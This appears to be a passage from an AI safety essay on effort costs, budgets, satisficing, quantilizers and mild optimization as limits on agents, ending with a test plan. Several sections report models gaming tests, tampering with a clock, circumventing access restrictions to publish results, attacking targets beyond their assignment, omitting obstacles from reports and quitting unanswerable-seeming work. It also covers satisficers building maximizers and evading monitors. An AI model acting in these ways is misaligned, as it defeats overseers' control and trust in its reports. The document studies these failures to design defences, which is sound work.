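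A higher effort cost and a lower weight on benefits can both make an agent turn down hard work, so researchers struggle to tell them apart in the dopamine experiments. Their effects differ when the agent chooses between two jobs that take the same effort. If one has an expected reward of 9 and the other 7, doubling the effort cost leaves the difference in their net value at 2, but halving the weight on benefits reduces it to 1. With the smaller difference, an agent whose choices are somewhat random would pick the worse job more often. Raising the effort cost is therefore the better way to make an agent work less without making its choices worse.

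An engineer who sets a budget for an agent also needs to plan for what happens when it runs out. An agent that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new server could do more damage by stopping than by finishing. The engineer could set the budget at 50 units and reserve the last 5 for undoing the work or handing it to a person. The agent would also need to know how much of the budget was left, so that it didn't start a job that required more.

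### How the reward changes the limit

An effort price alone sets no fixed limit on how much work an agent will do. If it has nothing better to do, the most effort it should accept is:

maximum effort = chance of success × reward / λ

With a 0.9 chance of success and an effort weight (λ) of 1.5, the agent should accept up to 0.9 × 10 / 1.5 = 6 units of effort for a reward of 10, and up to 600 for a reward of 1,000. The engineer can therefore make the agent a hundred times as persistent without changing λ, by giving it a goal worth a hundred times as much.

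The next table compares this linear penalty with three alternatives. The rising penalty is 0.25 times the square of the effort, so each unit of effort adds more to the penalty than the last.

| Rule | Maximum effort for a reward of 10 | For 1,000 | For 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear price | 6 | 600 | 600,000 |
| Rising price | 6 | 60 | 1,897 |
| Linear price, with rewards above 20 counted as 20 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
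| Linear price and a budget of 50 units | 6 | 50 | 50 |

The rising penalty per unit slows the increase, but only the reward cap and the budget stop it. With rewards capped at 20, no single goal can justify more than 20 / 1.5, or about 13.3 units, even if success is certain. But a thousand goals could still justify about 13,300 units in total. A budget can limit the total across all goals.

Bounding the reward doesn't limit effort either, unless effort is penalized. *Soft optimizer*, an encyclopedia-style entry on AI alignment, describes an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A 0.9999 chance of a pink car is better than a 0.999 chance, so the AI could keep using more resources to become slightly more certain. An effort penalty would make this pointless. If the reward were 10, raising the chance from 0.999 to 0.9999 would add 0.009 to the expected reward.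 With a penalty of λ = 1.5 per unit of effort, that gain would justify only 0.006 units.

Experiments on language models give some support for bounding rewards. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model's choice of each token (a short piece of text). When the reward had a weak influence, the answers were fine even without a bound. When it had a stronger influence, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40 percent of the answers to be at least as good as the ones it compared them with. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It didn't happen with a tight cap on the reward for each token, even when the reward had a stronger influence.

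The experiment measured the quality of written answers, as judged by another language model. It shows that a cap can protect a flawed reward from heavy optimization, but not that a cap makes an agent stop sooner, because it didn't measure how long a system pursued a goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that engineers need to limit both the reward and the amount of optimization. Less optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and a reshaped reward can still fail if a system optimizes it hard enough.

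Another way to limit an agent's pursuit of a reward is to satisfy its desire for that reward. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy work because it also wants a high score. If developers gave it the high score regardless of its work, it might concentrate on helping. This resembles feeding a rat before a session so that it presses less for food. It depends on the AI having a desire that developers can satisfy. Under the proposal, developers should first try to avoid creating unintended motivations and use satiation as a fallback.

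### What the agent may learn

Steven Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI suggests where an effort cost could go. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. It starts out almost useless and learns over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

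Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to have a slot for the reward function, where programmers can put any code they like. He says many choices, such as maximizing a bank balance, are obviously bad, and none is obviously good.

In his blog series, he describes how the two subsystems choose a plan together. The learning subsystem generates a plan. Learned components that he calls thought assessors predict what the plan will lead to, such as pain or a sweet taste, and estimate how good it is overall. The steering subsystem uses these predictions to score the plan. The plan persists and can lead to action if the score is positive, but the brain drops it and tries another if the score is negative.

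An engineer could add an assessor that predicts effort and train it on readings from a meter. Fixed code would multiply the prediction by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from the plan's score. The agent would learn how much work different plans take, but experience would not change the meter, λ or the subtraction. If the agent could also learn λ, rewards for hard work might lower it, as in learned industriousness.

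Suppose a plan scores 4 for curiosity and 6 for helping a user, and the assessor predicts 5 units of effort. With effort weighted at λ = 1.5, the total is 4 + 6 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent keeps the plan. If the engineer raises λ to 2.5, the total falls to −2.5 and the agent drops it. Byrnes points out that such a change takes effect immediately, whereas some simpler agents change their behavior only gradually after a change in reward. The engineer could also reduce the weight on curiosity without changing the weight on helping, which is more selective than a doctor can be with a dopamine drug.

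The agent would have to learn benefits and effort separately. If the benefit scores already had effort subtracted, the fixed code would subtract it again. The plan above would then score 2.5 − 7.5 = −5, and the agent would drop a plan that was worth doing.

An assessor trained on experience could also underestimate the effort that unfamiliar work requires. Byrnes, who says he has never taken cocaine, knows it would cause intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved because his thought assessors have learned little from reading about it. Similarly, an agent that had only done jobs of up to 10 units might know that a new project would take 10,000, while its assessor predicted far less. The assessor would then underestimate the effort needed for the very large projects that most concern a safety engineer. To guard against this, the fixed code could use the higher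 of the assessor's prediction and the estimate in the agent's written plan.

The agent might also learn to dislike the wrong thing. Byrnes thinks the brain roughly assigns credit or blame to whatever thought is active when something good or bad happens. If an agent receives a penalty for effort while a person checks its work, it could learn to avoid asking people to check. An engineer could exempt those checks from the penalty, but the agent would then have a reason to classify other work as checking.

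An agent could still gain control of its effort cost even if that cost is set in fixed code. Byrnes acknowledges that an AGI with goals for the future would want to control any switch that could change those goals. It could have the same reason to prevent changes to its effort cost.

### Satisficing

AI safety researchers have proposed several designs that limit how hard an agent optimizes without necessarily penalizing effort. The oldest is satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1956. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold.

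A penalty for thinking can produce the same behavior in an agent that maximizes. Suppose an agent looks at plans one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and can go back to the best one it has seen. If the best so far is worth b, looking at one more improves it by (10 − b)²/20 on average. If each look subtracts 0.2 from the agent's score, it should stop once it has a plan worth at least 8, because the expected improvement is then no more than 0.2. On average it will look at five plans. Without the penalty, it would never have a reason to stop.

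Higher stakes raise this threshold too. If the plans are worth between 0 and 1,000, the agent should keep searching until it finds one worth at least 980, which takes 50 plans on average. Rewards a hundred times larger therefore make the agent search ten times as much. An engineer can avoid this by setting the threshold by hand, but has to know in advance how good a plan needs to be.

The strongest objection to satisficing is that it permits extreme solutions. *Soft optimizer* considers an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes, even if it involves building a second AI that maximizes, and such a plan might be the easiest to find. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book on the danger of superintelligence, compares this to a lazy person who creates a harder-working mind to do everything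 for them. A penalty on effort would discourage the plan only if it counted the second AI's work as well as the agent's own.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes extreme plans unlikely by choosing partly at random. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a researcher, describes the method in *New paper* (2015). The engineer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent.

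Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and one of them looks excellent but would be a disaster. The person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. A maximizer that ranked it first would always choose it, but the quantilizer, picking at random from the top 10 percent, has a 1 in 100 chance. Taylor proved that the expected harm from picking this way is at most ten times that of choosing from the base distribution. For the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times.

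Quantilizing could also limit persistence. If people spend more than 100 hours on a task once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer that picked from the top 10 percent of their actions would do so at most once in 100 times.

One theory described earlier measures mental effort by how far someone departs from their habits, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of a base distribution departs from that distribution by log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. If the base distribution represents the agent's habits, this is something like an effort budget for each choice.

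The most serious problem is that small risks add up over many choices. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster over 100,000 independent choices would be about 63 percent. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Researchers also disagree about whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer. MIRI suggests that it might not, if handing work to a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent. The answer probably depends on whose behavior the base distribution is drawn from, since delegation would be ordinary among people who routinely hand work to AI agents.

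*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. In a discussion on its newsletter, the research group Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem and prefers AIs with diminishing marginal utility. Such AIs value each additional gain less than the last, and they can still maximize expected utility.

Google DeepMind doesn't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be cost-effective, because both restrict an agent's planning and execution on every task. An effort cost is more selective: it doesn't deter the agent from easy tasks, but makes it turn down hard ones with modest rewards, some of which may be the tasks people most want done.

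### Mild optimization

*Soft optimizer* defines mild optimization by its result. An AI asked to paint one car pink should paint it and stop, without trying to perfect the job. It should also limit side effects without trying to reduce them to exactly zero, because that could require extreme measures. The definition describes what an engineer wants but not how to build it. The main unsolved problem is keeping the optimization mild when the AI changes itself or builds something else.

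*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training wouldn't produce lasting mildness. Developers could penalize an AI for doing too much or for persisting with problems that take too much effort, but the essay predicts that this would be only a superficial fix. According to the essay, a plan to push the world in some direction is simpler than a plan to push a little, not too much, and never build anything that pushes harder, so the simpler kind of planning should win out as the AI becomes more capable.

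The essay offers this as a prediction about superintelligence and has no experiment to support it. Animals show that effort costs can influence a wide range of behavior throughout life, but a rat can't redesign itself. People can redesign themselves to a small extent, and they also build machines to save themselves work, which fits the essay's argument better.

Other researchers have looked for designs that don't maximize at all. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that there may be no single objective function that would make an AGI behave morally, and that safety research should put much more effort into alternatives.

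### Limiting computation and caring about effort

An external limit on computation can stop an agent without removing its incentive to continue. Suppose two agents each have 50 processor-hours for a job worth 10. The first has no effort penalty and uses all 50 hours to make success slightly more certain. The second has an effort penalty, λ, of 1.5 and stops after 6 hours because further work isn't worth it. If someone offers each agent another 1,000 hours, the first should accept and the second should decline.

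In the interview, Byrnes uses Joe Carlsmith's terms for a similar distinction. Option control prevents an AI from doing harm even if it wants to, for instance by cutting off its internet access. Motivation control changes what the AI wants. An effort budget is a form of option control, and an effort price is a form of motivation control. Byrnes regards option control as an extra layer of protection but not a plan on its own. However, the motivation he has in mind is concern for people, and an agent that dislikes work could still be indifferent to them.

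Companies already sell models with effort settings. In 2025, programmers using OpenAI's reasoning models could set reasoning effort to levels such as low, medium or high. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had a thinking budget, measured in tokens. Anthropic introduced a thinking budget for Claude that February and an effort setting in November, which also influenced how much the model used tools. Anthropic's documentation described the thinking budget as a target that the model might not follow exactly. A separate cap on output tokens was a strict limit.

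These settings let customers trade quality against speed and price. They don't work well as safety limits, because the customer can turn them up. They also apply to one request at a time, so a program that sends a new request whenever the last one ends could keep an agent working indefinitely, even if every request has a strict cap. A safety budget would have to cover the total work across requests, and someone other than the customer would have to set it.

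*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that companies wouldn't train agents to give up, because tenacious agents make more money. An optional effort setting is much easier to sell, since customers can choose less effort for easy jobs and still pay for more on hard ones.

### Proposals for lazy AI

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use effort costs as a safety measure for brain-like AGI. The closest proposals are about AI in general.

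Henage suggests penalizing an AI for hard work, especially immediate hard work. In his example, half of the AI's utility depends on staying below a work threshold for the first hour, a quarter on doing so for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. This could teach the AI to wait. After ten hours below the threshold, it would have secured 99.9 percent of that utility and could work without limit with only 0.1 percent at risk. If its goal was still worth more than that 0.1 percent, the penalty would have delayed the work without reducing it. A constant penalty per unit of effort would avoid this problem.

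*Lazy AI* proposes a reward of 1 when the AI has finished its task to a good-enough standard and become passive, and 0 otherwise. The AI should then stay dormant until a person gives it something else to do. But this reward doesn't limit how much work the AI does before it finishes. An AI that can't finish also gets nothing for stopping, so it has no reason to give up unless an effort cost is subtracted from its reward.

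Byrnes has suggested thought assessors for safety that could judge, for example, whether a plan is helpful, deceives anyone or has a low impact. An effort assessor isn't among his examples, but it would fit into the same design. The agent would still need the low-impact assessor for harmful plans that take very little effort.

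## Testing the limits and finding how they fail

An agent with an effort cost prefers whatever takes less work. The easier option may be what its designers want to prevent, because breaking a rule often takes less work than doing a job properly.

Suppose an agent can do a job honestly for 6 units of effort or use a forbidden shortcut for 1 unit. Both have a 0.9 chance of earning a reward of 10, so the expected reward is 9 either way. Subtracting the effort cost gives these values:

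| Effort price (λ) | Honest work | Forbidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.6 | −0.6 | 7.4 |
| 9 | −45 | 0 |

With no effort penalty, the agent has no reason to favor the shortcut. At a penalty of 1 it prefers the shortcut, and at 1.6 it refuses the honest work but still takes the shortcut. The engineer would have to raise the penalty above 9 to deter the shortcut, but any penalty above 1.5 stops the honest work.

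Penalizing effort helps when the harmful method takes more work than the honest one, as in the earlier example of wiring up people's faces to make them smile. An engineer can't assume that this is true of every job.

### Closing off shortcuts

Language models already take forbidden shortcuts when honest work can't succeed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks in one set and 54 percent in another, both based on repairs to real software. On a set of simpler problems, it cheated on only 2.9 percent.

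On an impossible task, honest work cannot succeed, so in the earlier example it is worth −6 with an effort penalty of 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the shortcut is still worth 8. The penalty therefore gets the agent to give up honest work, but the agent then takes the shortcut instead of stopping.

A separate penalty for breaking the rule would help because it wouldn't shrink when the violation was easy. At a price of 1, the expected penalty has to exceed 5 to make honest work the better choice. If a monitor catches only half of violations, the penalty itself has to exceed 10. The language-model monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the simpler problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs. A penalty that depends on getting caught also gives the agent a reason to hide what it did.

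Removing the shortcut is a better remedy. When the experimenters hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, though the models also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them prevented most of that drop in performance but left other ways to cheat.

If the engineer can't remove the shortcut, the agent should at least be able to stop and flag the task for a person instead of cheating. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

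### Agents that keep trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, the model was instructed to share its results only inside the company. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step.

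Their tendency to give up had protected OpenAI, although nobody seems to have designed it as a safeguard. A half-hour limit on that step would have stopped the newer model too. But an effort limit only prevents harmful actions that take more effort than it allows. A more capable model might find a way out in five minutes, so the engineer would have to keep lowering the limit as models improved.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity.

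An impossible task can lead an agent to go beyond its assignment instead of stopping. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face during a security test. One agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the attack was outside its assignment. Its reasons for continuing were that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same.

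OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own test, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what these models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different answers depending on how it scored cheating:

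| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The estimates also measure ability rather than persistence, since a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours. But cheating would affect a breakpoint too, because an agent that cheated at one step could go on to the next without having done the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in a later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

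### Getting a helper to do the work

An agent can also avoid effort by giving the work to something else. Suppose it has ten jobs that take 6 units of effort each, or 60 in total. If building a helper takes 15 units and directing it takes 1 unit per job, the total falls to 25. With these numbers, the helper saves effort if there are at least four jobs.

The agent may reduce its own effort without reducing the total. If the helper also uses 6 units per job, the total is 85 units, and an agent that counted the helper's effort as well as its own would do the jobs itself. If a more efficient helper needed only 2 units per job, the total would be 45, and the agent should still build it. Counting all the effort therefore wouldn't stop an agent from making useful tools.

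The helper might also pursue the goal without any limit. In 2011, Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, may turn themselves into maximizers. A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so on average it does at least as well as a satisficer with the same goal. If a satisficer has a plan that is good enough, having a maximizer carry it out should be good enough too. If the plan is complicated, becoming a maximizer may be easier than following it. Commenters pointed out that the satisficer could build a separate maximizer instead.

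One commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she wins 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins the toss, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

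But Sally could get the same result by deciding before the toss to turn down the 9 and sticking to that decision. Armstrong accepts this, but thinks it means that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. If she has a plan that meets her target without any rewriting, the argument gives her no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer. It shows only that becoming one would be acceptable, which is weaker than the claim in the title.

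The conclusion also depends on how the designer defines "enough". If an agent wants an expected 9 paperclips, it should accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, since the average is 10. If the designer instead caps the value of each outcome at 9 paperclips, that gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent should prefer a reliable 9. A maximizer of the average number would then be a poor replacement, because it might take the gamble.

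An effort penalty can strengthen or weaken Armstrong's argument, depending on the number of jobs. For a single job, using the helper in the earlier example takes 15 + 1 = 16 units of the agent's effort, while doing the job directly takes 6, so a lazy satisficer should work alone. For ten jobs, the same penalty favors using the helper. The danger is therefore greatest with large or repeated projects, unless the helper's work also counts toward the agent's effort.

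Another commenter pointed out that helpers could keep working after the satisficer has reached its goal, which may be the more practical problem. The best remedy is to give each helper a share of the original agent's budget and a time when it must stop. If an agent has 50 units and gives a helper 20, it should have 30 left. The helper's own helpers should draw on the 20.

Current agents aren't very good at building cheap replacements for themselves. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into something cheap that could run at scale. Each had a budget of 5 million tokens, and many used it all. In 48 of 60 runs, what the agent built did worse than the underlying model answering directly. Letting the runs go over budget helped some agents but didn't close the gap. These results are only weakly reassuring, because delegation becomes worthwhile as soon as agents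 get better at it.

Testers also need to see what the helpers are doing. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software that shows an agent's token use and its helpers' activity on one timeline, and demonstrates it on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. The software can help reveal hidden work after a run, but enforcing a budget requires a meter that can stop the work while it is happening.

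### Tampering with the meter

The thought assessor described in the previous section learns from a meter's readings, so it predicts the reading rather than the effort itself. Suppose a job takes 20 units of effort and has an expected reward of 9. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the job is worth −11. If the agent can spend 2 more units to make the meter show a tenth of the true figure, the reading will be 2.2 and the job will seem worth 6.8. Once the assessor has learned that tampering lowers the reading, the penalty will encourage the agent to tamper.

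Zhong and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which frontier models, including o3, tampered with the clock so that the scoring software would give them a higher score. An agent could use the same kind of trick to make its work appear to take less time.

The agent might also avoid finding out how much it had spent. In the discussion of his argument, Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. He concluded that it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

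The best remedy is to keep the meter where the agent can't change it. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) does this in a benchmark where models improve other agents' code. A separate program records their spending and every change they make. Engineers should also compare the meter with an independent record, such as the computing bill. If the meter shows 2.2 units and the bill shows 22, the system should stop.

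Budgets can also fail without tampering. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets, and proposes a way for programmers to enforce the limit in code. This would be safer than trusting the agent to keep count.

### Training that wears the cost away

If an agent can change λ, further training could gradually lower it, as in learned industriousness. For example, if each round of training lowers λ by a tenth, ten rounds will reduce it from 1.5 to about 0.52, and the most effort the agent will accept for an expected reward of 9 will rise from 6 units to 17.

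Keeping λ in fixed code prevents this, but other parts of the agent can compensate. If training teaches the agent to predict three times as much benefit from every job, a λ of 1.5 will have no more effect than a λ of 0.5 had before. The engineer therefore has to check the predicted benefits against the actual ones.

A limit that exists only as an instruction can lose its effect during a single run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training them to remember helped, but a limit enforced by another program wouldn't depend on the model's memory.

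An agent that learns to respect a budget on one kind of task may also fail to do so on another. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict how much more budget a task would need, or to declare it impossible. On a different kind of task, the trained models scored only 17 to 36 percent of what they had scored on the original one. An agent trained to stop on programming tasks might therefore not stop when managing a warehouse.

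Every round of training therefore needs new tests, including tests on unfamiliar work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that these two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A change like that could cause a give-up rule to fail if it relied on the agent's own progress reports.

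### Stakes that outweigh the cost

A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed effort cost, as in the earlier calculation, even if the agent is very unlikely to get the reward. A one-in-a-million chance at a reward of a billion is worth 1,000 on average, which would justify about 667 units of effort at a cost of 1.5 per unit. If rewards are capped at 20, the same chance is worth only 0.00002 and justifies almost no effort.

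A reward cap and a budget together are the best protection, but a task with truly high stakes may need more than the budget allows. If restoring a hospital's records would take 60 units and the budget is 50, the agent should ask for a larger budget before it starts.

An agent may not detect in time that it needs more budget. Lin and colleagues also replayed parts of runs by five leading models and asked each model how much budget it still needed. On every kind of task, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that ended in failure, they predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. A separate program should therefore trigger a review at a fixed point, such as half the budget, instead of waiting for the agent to ask. A person could then decide whether the stakes justify more work.

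### Quitting too soon

A limit can also make an agent give up on work it should finish. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave language models questions with a budget and a list of prices. A local search cost 18 units, a deep research tool cost 260, and asking a person cost 520. GPT-5.4 declined to answer 47 percent of the answerable questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 59 percent.

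In one example, GPT-5.4 had a budget of 480 units. It spent 228 on steps that each required fewer units than the deep research tool, and then gave up. That tool would have found the answer, but it required more than the 252 units left. Of the three models tested this way, GPT-5.4 spent the least on average but the most per success.

On the same benchmark, Gemini also went over budget on 99 percent of the questions it could have answered with little searching. Simply raising the penalty on effort would be a poor solution for a model that both searches too much on easy questions and gives up on hard ones.

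An agent may also stop pursuing its goal without reporting that it has quit. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test. After an explosion destroyed its most valuable items, the model did little but farm potatoes for several hours. This is one run of a game, but it shows why a tester should record what an agent does as well as how long it stays active.

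Some wrong decisions to quit are worth accepting. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose a similar rule loses 4 successes in 100 jobs and saves 60 percent of the effort on 50 jobs that would have failed anyway. If each of those 50 jobs takes 6 units of effort, the rule saves 180 units, which are worth 270 if each unit is valued at 1.5. The rule is worthwhile for ordinary jobs, where each success is worth 10 and the lost successes total 40, but not for important ones, where each success is worth 100 and the total is 400.

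The best remedy is to reward the agent for quitting only when someone confirms that the task was impossible. Suppose a correct report earns 10 and an incorrect one earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 95 percent chance that a task is impossible, reporting it is worth 9.5, more than the 8 expected from the shortcut in the earlier example. If it thinks the chance is only 10 percent, reporting is worth 1, less than the 3 expected from honest work. The engineer would still have to block the shortcut on possible tasks, where it remains worth 8.

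*BSBench* (2025) suggests using impossible tasks in training to reward agents for stopping early. The training would also need plenty of possible tasks. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning without first training the model on examples, the model sometimes ended up calling everything impossible.

### Commercial pressure

If companies make agents more persistent because that earns more money, some of the harm won't appear in ordinary performance scores. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several attempts, the average success rate on ordinary software repairs rose from 80 to 83 percent, while cheating on the impossible versions of those repairs rose from 33 to 38 percent. A customer who compared only the ordinary scores would choose the more persistent setup.

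Developers also have a good reason to stop agents from quitting too early. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to make language models run more efficiently, lists settling too early on a solution and reward hacking among the agents' main failures. A developer who fixed early quitting by rewarding persistence could make reward hacking more common.

But customers also save money when agents don't waste effort. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that showing agents their remaining budget could improve their results. In one comparison on tasks that involved talking with users, agents that could see their budget did at least as well with about 18 percent fewer tool calls. Developers could sell this kind of limit as a feature.

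A limit that reduces sales needs outside support. Large customers or regulators could require developers to publish cheating rates on impossible tasks alongside their success rates, and to get independent approval before raising a safety budget. This would make it harder for developers to win customers by quietly removing the limit.

### A test plan

The animal experiments suggest a way to test for most of these failures. The numbers below are for an agent with an effort price of 1.5, a total budget of 50 units, and jobs with a 0.9 chance of earning 10. Testers would need to choose their own thresholds and write them down before seeing any results.

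| Test | What the testers change | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rising work requirement | The effort a job takes, from 1 unit upward | The agent accepts jobs that take more than 6 units, or doesn't stop sooner when the price rises |
| Equal-effort control | The reward, while both options take the same work | The agent chooses the smaller reward more often after the price rises |
| Impossible tasks | Whether honest work can succeed | The agent breaks a rule, falsely reports success or exceeds its budget; or it gives up on over 5 percent of matching tasks that are possible and worth doing |
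| Changed stakes | The reward, from nothing to 100 times its usual size | Total work exceeds 50 units, rule-breaking increases, or the agent keeps working for no reward |
| Available helpers | Whether the agent can create or hire helpers | Combined work exceeds 50 units, a helper is missing from the meter, or anything continues after an order to stop |
| Further training | The agent's training, with the limits left alone | Any earlier test now fails, or the breakpoint rises by more than the margin set in advance |

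The rising requirement should be tested in the two versions suggested earlier for a component modeled on the ACC, with the extra work either known at the start or added partway through. An agent that has spent 3 units should continue if 5 remain but stop if 8 remain, because only the remaining work should matter. An agent that stops only in the first version has a limit on which goals it takes up, but not on how long it persists with them.

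This test also checks whether the agent responds to its limits. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 some budgets too small for the deep research tool and others large enough, but its use of the tool rose only from 0 to 3 percent. A model can therefore have a budget in its instructions and make almost the same choices whatever its size.

An equal-effort control can also show why an agent breaks rules. Testers would first set honest work and a forbidden shortcut at 6 units of effort each, then reduce the shortcut to 1. If the agent takes the shortcut only when it is easier, the effort cost is probably the cause. If it takes the shortcut both times, lowering the effort cost won't solve the problem.

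The impossible tasks should include an easy way to report the problem. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that agents sometimes made up missing parts of a task, skipped steps or claimed success too early, even when they could have reported that the task was infeasible. Mixing in similar-looking tasks that are possible prevents an agent from passing by giving up on everything.

Tests that vary the stakes should also remove them, for example by feeding a rat before a session. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports failures resembling runaway optimization in language models on simple tests with biological and economic themes, so testers shouldn't assume that an agent will stop once it has enough.

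To test whether helper agents stop, testers could use what Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a stand-down drill. They order the agents to stop, then check that none is still active or has access to any system. The article says the drill has to include agents working as a team. Testers should also run it after the original agent has finished, since a forgotten helper is most likely to keep going then.

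A few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent follows its rules. An agent that breaks no rules in 100 independent runs could still break them about 3 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. Even that many would mean little if the agent could tell it was being tested. In the post about GPT-6.2, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Testers should therefore hide some tests among ordinary jobs and base others on real incidents, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.
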